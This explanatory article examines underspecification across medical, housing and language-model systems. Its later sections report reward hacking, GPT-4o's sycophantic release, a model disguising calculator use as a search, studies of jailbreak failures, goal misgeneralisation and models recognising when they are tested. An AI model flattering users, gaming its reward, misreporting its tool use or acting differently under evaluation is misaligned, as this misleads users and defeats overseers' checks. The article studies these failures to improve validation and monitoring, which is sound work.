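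The model's weights stayed the same when the COVID-19 pandemic changed the patient population. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (2024) reports that alerts per patient rose substantially across a sample of 24 hospitals, and that at least one large academic hospital switched the model off. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well in the groups with and without COVID-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly. The shift may therefore have pushed more patients over the alert threshold without making the ranking much worse. Other runs of the pipeline would have sent the extra alerts too, because their weights would have been almost the same.

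In 2022, Epic released a second version that replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The new version also adopted a standard clinical definition of sepsis. Epic now recommended training the model on a hospital's own data before use, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

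*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had fine-tuned its own copy. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

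Underspecification could matter more in the second version, because boosted trees are often trained on random samples of the patients and inputs, and each site now has its own copy. The four-site comparison can't show whether it does, though, because each copy was run only on its own hospital's patients. The original model had identical weights at the same four sites, yet its AUROC varied by 0.19 between them, so differences between sites could easily account for a spread of 0.10.

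Wong and colleagues suggest several such differences. The new version did better where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and worse at specialist hospitals with more complex cases. It also can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases from the analysis. Researchers could separate these effects from chance in training by training several copies of the model at each hospital and testing every copy at all four.

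The improvement doesn't show what caused the original failure either. Epic changed the method, the target and the training data together, so the gain could have come from any of them. The gain does show that a better model was possible, but Epic built that model with a different pipeline.

The new version's measured performance also depends on whether researchers evaluate it by patient stay or by individual prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 preprint, reported an AUROC of 0.86 when using the highest score from each patient's stay and 0.62 when counting each prediction separately.

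In August 2025, according to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still ran the first.

### What the sepsis model did to patients

The evaluations show that the original model missed many cases and added to staff workloads. In the 2021 Michigan study, it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations. Only 183 of these, about one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. STAT reports that there were so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off.

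Any harm to patients has to be inferred from these figures. A doctor who has learned to ignore alerts might miss a real one, or might be falsely reassured by a low score. But the Michigan, Colorado and four-site studies measured predictions, and none compared deaths with and without the model. Kamran and colleagues cite a study in which patients with sepsis didn't receive antibiotics any sooner when the model was used. This is evidence that the model didn't help, but much weaker evidence that it harmed patients.

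### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy passed a demanding test before nurses used it. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared it with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The system detected 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the graders detected 74%. But all the images were gradable, so the test could not measure how the system would perform on the ungradable photographs taken in clinics.

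For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that were too bright, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images in its first six months. Slow internet connections also delayed results. A patient whose image was rejected might have to travel to a specialist, even if a person could have read the photograph.

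Most of the trouble came from the quality of the images and the way the clinics worked. If the grading network had been retrained twenty times, every version would have faced the same poorly darkened rooms and slow internet. Retraining might have changed a few decisions if the part that judges image quality was itself a trained model, since different runs could disagree about a slightly blurred photograph.

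The grading itself seems to have remained accurate. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the national programme between December 2018 and March 2020, and found an accuracy of 94.7% for sight-threatening retinopathy. Regional retina specialists re-read every image as a safeguard. About 32% of the patients received a referral, whether for ungradable images, poor eyesight or signs of disease.

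These studies provide evidence of delay, extra work for nurses and some unnecessary referrals, but they don't show that anyone lost sight because of the system. Researchers noticed the problems within months because they were watching the clinics from an early stage, which is unusual. The old routine had weaknesses too. Nurses assessed the photographs before sending them to an ophthalmologist, and Beede and colleagues report that the nurses' ability to recognise the disease varied.

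D'Amour and colleagues at Google came close to running the retraining test on a system of this kind when they compared ten retinal models on images from a type of camera not used in training. But they had only 287 of those images, and they measured how well the models ranked patients, not how many photographs a system would reject. The comparison, like their kidney-injury experiment, demonstrates a risk in the laboratory. It can't explain the trouble in the Thai clinics.

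### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them. To make a profit, it had to forecast what each home would sell for months later. On November 2, 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the programme. It had written down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to sell them for. The home-buying division lost $422 million before tax that quarter.

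The company planned to cut about 1,600 jobs, a quarter of its staff. This harm is well documented, unlike the medical harm in the other two cases, but its cause is less clear. Chief executive Rich Barton said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The announcement contains no validation results for the forecasting model, so outsiders can't compare the model's performance before and after release.

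A market change is consistent with what happened at Zillow. The company bought 9,680 homes in the quarter and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), so it was left holding thousands of homes whose value depended on future prices. Operations also played a part, because the longer a home waits for repairs, the further ahead its price must be forecast. About two weeks before the closure, Zillow had stopped signing new contracts to buy homes, citing a backlog of renovations and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*.

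Another possible cause is that owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose Zillow's offers are right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve of standard deviation σ, and owners accept only offers above the true value. The average overpayment on the homes it buys is then

σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ.

Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or about $400,000 each. With a σ of 5%, it would overpay by about $16,000 a home, and with a σ of 10%, by about $32,000. For comparison, the write-down came to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter. The calculation is only an illustration, because it assumes that owners know exactly what their homes are worth and ignores Zillow's fees. But it shows how unpredictable forecasts could lose money even with no overall bias. Twenty retrained models with the same typical error would overpay by the same average amount, though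 on somewhat different homes.

A rival's losses also suggest a shared cause. Opendoor, which ran a similar business with a separate model, wrote down its homes by $573 million a year after Zillow did. *One Year Later* (2022) calculates that the two write-downs were nearly identical per home in inventory. However, because the losses came a year apart, a single turn in the market can't fully explain both. Zillow may have had a worse forecast in 2021, or a more aggressive policy for turning forecasts into offers.

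Some retrainings of Zillow's model might have done better. If two runs fitted past prices equally well but one predicted slower growth, using that run would have led Zillow to make lower offers, buy fewer homes and lose less money. Validation on past sales might not have distinguished between the two, just as early case counts can't distinguish between epidemic forecasts. But all the runs would have learned from the same rising market, and they may all have overestimated price growth. The public evidence can't show whether retraining would have helped, so the loss shouldn't count as a case of underspecification.

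The retraining test would have been fairly easy for Zillow to run, because sale prices are public in most US states. The company could have checked twenty retrained models against homes it never bought as well as those it did.

### An investigation that rebuilt the models

After the sepsis model's problems became known, journalists at STAT and researchers at MIT investigated how such models perform over time. For *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022), they trained new models on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, to replicate the approaches of Epic and of Dascena, another company that makes a sepsis model. Some of the models got worse. The largest drop was in a recurrent neural network, which reads a patient's record in time order. With Epic's inputs, its AUROC fell over a decade from 0.729 to 0.525, barely better than guessing.

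The investigators looked for the cause in two kinds of distribution shift, technical drift (changes in how hospitals record their data) and clinical drift (changes in patients and their care). If a hospital replaces its diagnosis codes, for example, every run that uses the old codes loses the same information, but some runs may depend on the codes more than others and so lose more accuracy.

The study shows that outsiders can rebuild something like a commercial model and learn from how it fails, but it does not directly test Epic's product. Epic's model was a logistic regression trained on other hospitals' records, and a recurrent network can vary far more between runs. A fall in one model's score also does not show whether other runs of its pipeline would have fallen as far. To find that out, researchers would have to train each design many times, keep the runs that scored equally well in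 the early years, and compare them in the later ones.

### Why investigators rarely retrain

A company normally releases one model, and the product contains no record of any other training runs. To repeat the training years later, an investigator needs the original data, code and settings, and ideally the same software versions. The company may not have kept them all. Even if it has, its customers mostly want a replacement, and it probably gains little from proving that it could have released a better model.

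Hospitals can't run the test themselves when the pipeline is proprietary. The Michigan researchers could compare Epic's scores with their patients' records, but they could not retrain the model on data from Epic's three health systems. Even ordinary validation results can be hard to obtain. Wong and colleagues cite a video meeting with two Epic employees as their source for Epic's validation of the second version. Singh has called for more open-source models that hospitals can easily check and turn off.

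The test also needs correct outcomes from the place where the model failed, and often there are none. Bennett and colleagues point out that no test for sepsis has been accepted as definitive. Researchers usually infer sepsis from the patient's record, and Wong and colleagues used a definition that requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If the doctors and the model both missed a case, the data may list that patient as not having sepsis. If all twenty retrained models missed it too, they would all be scored as correct.

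A model in use can also change the recorded outcomes, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that later mark the patient as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the accuracy they measured, although the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the new version arrived. In a retraining test, models that happen to resemble the released one would have an advantage on such records.

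Hospitals could avoid part of this problem by running several models from the start and letting only one send alerts. At the four sites, the original sepsis model kept scoring patients without sending alerts after the second version took over, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. Because each site already trains its own copy of the second version, Epic could train several copies there with different seeds and score patients with all of them. If the copy sending alerts failed, the hospital could check whether the others had failed on the same patients.

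## Whether large language models share the problem

Most of the experiments so far involved models that researchers could afford to train several times. Developers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, usually train their biggest network once and build their products on it. Such a pipeline could easily be underspecified, but this is much harder to check with only one training run.

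A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The developer pretrains it to make these predictions on an enormous collection of text, then fine-tunes it on examples of good responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model generates responses, a scoring system rates them, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated responses more likely.

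Randomness affects every stage of training. It also affects the replies, because chatbots normally choose each token partly at random. Different replies to the same question therefore don't show that two models differ, so researchers have to collect many replies from each.

### One pretraining, one release

Training on broad data may make a model's behaviour depend less on chance. A misleading clue that works in one source of text often fails in another, so training on many sources is less likely to favour it. In the speech-recognition study by Ginjala and colleagues, the seed mattered less once the recordings became more varied. But a chatbot's behaviour can vary in many more ways than a classifier's. Two models with the same score on a mathematics test may differ in how readily they flatter a user, admit ignorance or refuse a request, none of which the test measures.

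Repeated pretraining would show how much the choice of run matters, but it is expensive. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites a team that pretrained a 7-billion-weight model ten times. Each run took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip. Fifty such runs would occupy 1,000 of these chips for a month. The computing a run needs grows roughly with the number of weights times the amount of text. A model with ten times as many weights, trained on fifty times as much text, would therefore need about 500 times as much computing per run, and a company that can only just afford one such run won't pay for fifty.

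The stakes of a single training run are also higher. If each hospital trains its own copy of a sepsis model, a poor copy affects only one hospital. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and it had the same default personality for all of them. But a fault that affects so many people at once is hard to miss if users can see it.

### What repeated training has shown

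For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs at each size used the same text but differed in starting weights and data order. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across runs of the same size, except in two of the fifty runs, and the researchers call language modelling "largely stable".

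The two exceptions are not cases of underspecification, because their accuracy fell and any ordinary test would reject them. They still wasted computing, and statistics calculated from the weights could be used to identify them reliably only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Although average scores were steady across seeds, the models often disagreed on individual answers. Cohen's kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. On a question with four equally popular options, two models with that kappa would choose the same one about 62% of the time. These small models get many questions wrong, which gives them more room to disagree, so stronger models would probably disagree less. Measures of gender bias also varied widely. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests, whereas D'Amour's team treated a similar spread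 in BERT as a real difference between models.

Results for somewhat larger models are mixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, and still varied substantially when the data order stayed fixed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights had nearly identical average scores (54.3, 54.0 and 54.5). But the effect of an extra training stage on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team with one run could have concluded that the stage helped or that it hurt.

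Chang and colleagues studied safety behaviour. They started with 75 models of 1 billion weights each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 collections of text, using three seeds per collection. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, to produce 150 models. They then measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 unsafe requests, and compared the models' patterns of failure after correcting for chance in the replies.

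Two models built on the same pretraining run failed on almost exactly the same requests, with a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the models had different pretraining seeds but the same text, and to 0.779 when the text differed too. The choice of text accounted for about half of the variation in how often a model failed overall, and the pretraining run accounted for about a third.

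Recording the seed would not have let a developer recreate a model. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own hardware, the correlation was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for new seeds on the same text. Tiny differences in the order of arithmetic on the chips were apparently enough to produce a different model. Jordan found a similar effect after changing a single starting weight.

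Chang and colleagues' results are the best evidence that language models share the problem. Changing the fine-tuning seed hardly affected which requests got through, but changing the pretraining seed affected it a lot. This is awkward for developers, who can afford to vary only the fine-tuning seed. Teney and colleagues found the same pattern in tissue images. However, Chang and colleagues compared all the runs, including those whose overall failure rates differed, so this isn't a strict test of equally validated models. The results also show no clear trend with size from which to predict the behaviour of a model hundreds of times larger. A new pretraining seed lowered the correlation by 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion.

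### Three seeds of a 35-billion-weight model

Fine-tuning can also go wrong by chance in a large model. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training datasets, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. The three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a Greek reasoning test. The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe they had measured.

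They calculate that reliably detecting an effect of 6.3 points, the largest they wanted to check, would take about 11 runs of each version, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. These counts are rough because the standard deviation was estimated from only three runs, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. One comparison between recipes did hold up, because it drew on 15 separately trained models.

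All three models reasoned in Greek and at similar length, typically 132, 148 and 152 words. But the low-scoring model failed to put its answer in the requested form on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so formatting failures may explain part of its drop.

This is instability, like that of BERT-large in Jordan's experiments. The test scores differ, so a developer who trained all three models would discard the worst. The result is relevant to underspecification mainly as a warning about relying on a single run, since a developer who had only the model that scored 68.7 would probably have blamed the data.

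A much smaller Turkish model also behaved differently from seed to seed. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that its final recipe, run with three seeds on identical data, produced models that failed an identity check 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials. The developers now train with three seeds in every round and ignore single-point differences.

### Reward models that agree on the test

Reinforcement learning adds another place where underspecification can enter. People can't rate the millions of responses that a chatbot generates in training, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their ratings. They show people pairs of responses and record which one each person prefers. If the reward model gives response A to prompt x a score of r(x, A), it predicts that people will prefer A to B with probability

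1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A))).

Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The held-out test measures the share of new pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score.

The developer then trains the chatbot to maximise

average reward − λ × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance measures how far the chatbot's responses have moved from those it gave before. A small λ lets them move a long way. This matters because the reward model learned from one kind of response and must now score another. Training itself causes this distribution shift, and it pushes the responses towards whatever the reward model overrates. Researchers call the result *reward hacking*.

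In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, including D'Amour and Heller, tested whether equally good reward models would lead to different chatbots. They pretrained a language model called T5 five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights. They then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model for each of three tasks, two in summarising and one in helpful conversation, which gave 25 reward models per size for each task. The models are old now, but few later experiments have repeated the pretraining of reward models.

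Held-out accuracy varied little across the reward models, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 new responses to a prompt, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time, both for helpful conversation and for summaries of Reddit posts.

Some of that disagreement is harmless, because several of the 16 responses may be about equally good. Stronger evidence of the problem is that other reward models from the same pretraining run scored the winning responses highly, while reward models from different runs scored them significantly lower. Part of the winning responses' scores therefore came from peculiarities of one pretraining run. The reward models' rankings diverged further as reinforcement learning moved the chatbot away from its starting point.

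### Why averaging helped only partly

An obvious remedy is to average several reward models, so that one model's mistake has less influence. But two models that predict the same preferences can give different scores, because adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues made the scores comparable by adding a small penalty that keeps the sum of the scores for each pair of responses close to zero.

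They then used the reward models to pick the best of several summaries, and had a larger reward model compare each pick with an ordinary summary. With a single reward model of 3 billion weights, the pick won 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five from different pretraining runs raised it to 90%. Varying the pretraining seed again helped more than varying only the fine-tuning seed, though it takes more compute.

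Averaging can't remove mistakes that the reward models share. Suppose each of k reward models makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If the errors of any two reward models have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores of five models leaves 60% of a single model's error variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves about 50%. Reinforcement learning then pushes the chatbot towards the responses whose scores the shared error raises most.

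Eisenstein and colleagues saw this happen. In their preference data for helpful conversation, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning with the averaged reward, about half of the model's responses were lists. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy made them short and removed their numbers. In the terms used for hospital models, averaging helps against underspecification but does not remove structural failure.

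*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later supported this finding, showing that averaging provably reduces reward hacking when the reward models are unbiased, but not when models fine-tuned from the same base share their errors. Researchers have also looked for ways to average with less compute, for example by retraining only a small set of added weights or by averaging the weights of several models. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the versions they know of vary only the fine-tuning, so these methods save compute but omit the variation in pretraining seed that helped most.

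### The GPT-4o release of April 2025

A reward signal was central to the best-documented failure of a chatbot release. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

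The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

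OpenAI had tested the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small share of users (A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

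OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release checks. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a vague unease against favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

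Staff watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend after the update, and by Sunday they could see the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't estimate in either of its two accounts how many people the update harmed.

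OpenAI also changed its release rules so that behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality can now block a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the user trial looks good. Previously, the evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company added sycophancy tests to the release process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates in future.

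This was plainly a gap in validation, because the model passed its tests but behaved badly in a way that nobody had tested. The pipeline was underspecified only if it could also have produced a model that scored as well without being sycophantic. The version that OpenAI restored isn't evidence of this, because it came from an earlier pipeline with different rewards. If rewarding thumbs-up ratings favours agreeable answers, most seeds would probably have produced a sycophantic model, which would make the failure structural.

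The user trial supports this reading, since users seemed to like the sycophantic version and a less flattering model might well have scored lower. The offline evaluations, however, may have been unable to distinguish between models that differed in sycophancy. OpenAI could have tested this by training versions with slightly different weights on the thumbs-up reward and checking whether they did equally well offline despite differing in sycophancy, but its accounts include no such comparison. Retraining the update with several seeds and reward weights would answer the question, and would require repeating only the later stages of training.

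### Two goals that agree during training

AI safety researchers study a related problem called *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns to competently pursue an objective that matches the intended one throughout training but differs from it afterwards.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem with CoinRun, a simple video game. A program starts at the left of each level and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, so reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained program still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

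Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, because pursuing the two objectives no longer earned the same reward.

Goal misgeneralisation is closely related to underspecification. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) consider two settings of a network's weights that perform equally well in training but behave differently in new conditions. Which one training produces depends partly on chance and partly on the kinds of solution the training method tends to find. Goal misgeneralisation is the special case in which the system remains capable in the new conditions but pursues the wrong goal.

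Unlike in the seed experiments, the failure in CoinRun appeared consistently across several seeds. A coin-seeking program would have scored just as well in training, but ordinary training strongly favoured the simpler habit of going right, as it favoured the digit in Teney's collages. Retraining the program twenty times would therefore probably produce twenty failures.

Language models can fail in a similar way. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples of conversations in which the computer asks a person for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. When given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher responded with "What's 6?" before answering. The ambiguity was in the prompt rather than the training data, because the examples fit both "ask for what is missing" and "always ask something first".

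If OpenAI's explanation is right, the GPT-4o update is a different kind of failure from the one in CoinRun, where the reward was correct, because the update's training reward favoured agreeable answers.

### Behaviour in tests and in real traffic

A chatbot that behaves well only in tests can also pass the same tests as one that always behaves well, if it can recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from ordinary tests, depending on the kind of test. This doesn't prove that the model behaves differently in tests, but it makes good test results harder to trust.

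Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tried a more realistic test. They took recent ChatGPT conversations and replaced the old model's last response with one from the new model. Automated graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of a tool, and the researchers used these counts to forecast how the model would behave after release. They checked the forecasts by running the same graders on real traffic once the model was released. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

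OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports results for categories of forbidden content where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The company's usual collection of difficult prompts predicted the right direction 54% of the time, little better than chance, while replayed conversations did so 92% of the time. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

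For GPT-5.4, replay did about as well overall as assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous release, and its predictions were closer in only 11 of the 20 categories. Replay was more useful where behaviour changed, with closer predictions in 8 of 11 such categories.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the live one, which engineers may be able to fix. The difficulty of measuring rare failures is a more lasting limit, because OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

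Another developer's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a narrower comparison between how often the model writes that it is in a test during safety evaluations and how often it does so in real traffic. A much higher rate in the evaluations suggests that they are unrealistic. The report warns that a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

Outsiders can't replay private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. That is accurate enough for an independent group to get a rough idea of which failures are common.

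These comparisons show that a chatbot's test results can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use, but each release involved a single model. A deliberate change in training or chance variation in one run could have caused a kind of misbehaviour to double between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A developer could separate the two causes by fine-tuning several copies of the next model with different seeds and replaying the same conversations through all of them. If Chang's results hold for larger models, this test would still miss most of the variation, because every copy would share one pretraining run.

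## What monitoring after release can detect

Investigators can rarely retrain a failed model, so a hospital or bank usually has to recognise a poor one from its behaviour in use. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *All models are local*, argue that hospitals should plan for this from the start, because no test before release can show that a model will work at a particular site. They recommend *local validation*, in which each hospital tests a model on its own patients before using it and keeps repeating the test while the model is in service.

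### Testing a model where it will be used

In medicine, the usual final test of a model is external validation, which uses patients from elsewhere. Youssef and colleagues object that researchers often pick outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. Many models also rely on operational inputs, which reflect how a hospital delivers care. They write that if a model predicted readmissions equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible. Their main commercial example is Epic, which decided to fit its sepsis model to each hospital.

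The procedure starts with the hospital's past records. The hospital then runs the model on live patients without showing anyone the results, adjusts the model using the data collected, and repeats the checks after the model goes into service.

A local test suits the problem of underspecification because it checks the released model itself on the patients it will be used for, and can reveal a failure whatever its cause. A hospital that fine-tunes the model has to test it again, because fine-tuning at each site produces a new model, which could be a poor one.

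Youssef and colleagues also suggest that external validation may be unnecessary, a stronger position than most take. *From bedside to bench* calls it essential for any tool used outside its original setting, while accepting that no tool is ever fully validated. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* proposes matching the amount of validation to how widely a hospital group intends to use the model. The more moderate view seems right, mainly because a small hospital may wait many months for enough cases to test a model properly and has to rely on evidence from elsewhere until then.

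### Comparing with the right standard

A common way to monitor a model is to chart its accuracy by month and send an alert when the latest month is worse than the previous one. This method cannot detect a model that was poor from its first day. For example, the hypothetical Model B is right only half the time for one small group. At the clinic where that group makes up half the patients, the model scores about 70% in the first month and about 70% a year later, so the chart stays flat and no alert goes out. The failure is visible only when these scores are compared with the 90% that Model B scored before release.

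*ReclAIm* (2025), a monitoring tool for medical imaging, compares a model's live results with those of its original evaluation and flags the model for retraining when performance declines by more than a chosen percentage.

At the original hospital, even this comparison would miss the problem, because Model B averages 90% there. The team has to compare results group by group. If the hospital sees 1,000 patients a month, about 20 belong to the small group. Model B will get about ten of them wrong, whereas a model with 90% accuracy on that group would get about two wrong. One month is enough to notice the difference if somebody looks at that group and knows the right answers.

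The team should also set a minimum accuracy for each group in advance, say 85%, based on what patients need. Model B was already right only half the time for this group on the held-out test, so if the team uses that score as the baseline, it will again find no change.

A site also needs to compare one month with the next to detect changes, such as a new scanner or a routine update that happens to install a worse model.

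### Running a model silently

In silent running, the model makes predictions on live cases, but staff don't see them and work as before. When the true outcomes arrive, the team compares them with the stored predictions. This shows how the model performs at the site before anyone depends on it. It can also expose practical faults that old records may hide, such as a blood result that reaches the system too late to be used. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) describes running a candidate model in parallel as standard practice at large payment processors.

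A silent trial doesn't show how people will respond to the model. Doctors may ignore its alerts or trust them too much. The trial also covers only the period when it runs, so a model tested in summer might fail during the winter flu season.

Lenders learn whether an applicant will repay only if they approve the loan. If a new model would approve people whom the existing process refuses, running it silently does not show whether those people would repay, and they are the applicants for whom the choice of model matters.

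### How many cases it takes

Suppose a model detected 80% of patients with a disease in validation, and a hospital wants to know if its sensitivity there is only 70%. The hospital uses a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size. If p₀ is the validated sensitivity and p₁ the lower one, the number of true cases required is about

n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

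With p₀ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.7, the two terms in the numerator are 0.658 and 0.386. The square of their sum is 1.090, and dividing by 0.01 gives 109 patients who have the disease. A site that sees 20 such patients a month would need nearly five and a half months.

| True sensitivity | Cases needed | One site (20 a month) | A quarter of the site's patients (5 a month) | Ten sites together (200 a month) |
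|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 419 | 21 months | 7 years | 2 months |
| 70% | 109 | 5.5 months | 22 months | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 60% | 29 | 6 weeks | 6 months | 4 to 5 days |

These times leave out *label delay*, the time it takes to learn the true outcome after a prediction. If each diagnosis takes three months to confirm, the single site needs about eight and a half months to detect the fall to 70%. In that time, the model misses about 17 more patients than it would have at its validated sensitivity.

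Label delay varies greatly between fields. Solozobov reports that banks learn about card fraud after days or weeks, when customers notice charges they didn't make. Insurance claims can take months or years to resolve, and some clinical outcomes take years. The model in the prostate-cancer study predicted survival over ten years, so fully checking its prediction for a new patient would take a decade. Regulated firms also need time to approve a replacement model.

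Pooling data across sites shortens the time needed to detect a fault that affects all of them, but it can hide a failure at one site. If one of ten equal sites has a sensitivity of 60% and the others have 80%, the combined figure is 78%. A vendor can pool the data to look for shared faults, but each site still has to examine its own results.

Expert review can replace some of the waiting. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) studied a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain, using a random sample of the head scans that 44 UK hospitals had sent to a remote-reading company. Several of the paper's authors work for Qure.ai, which develops imaging software. Random sampling matters because a review of flagged scans alone can't find the bleeds that the software missed. But when the disease is rare, experts have to read many scans to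 find enough cases. If one scan in ten shows a bleed, they have to read about 1,090 scans to find 109 cases.

### Tests that allow a check every day

Few teams would wait five months before looking at the results. If they test each month's new cases at the 5% significance level, a good model has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.95¹²).

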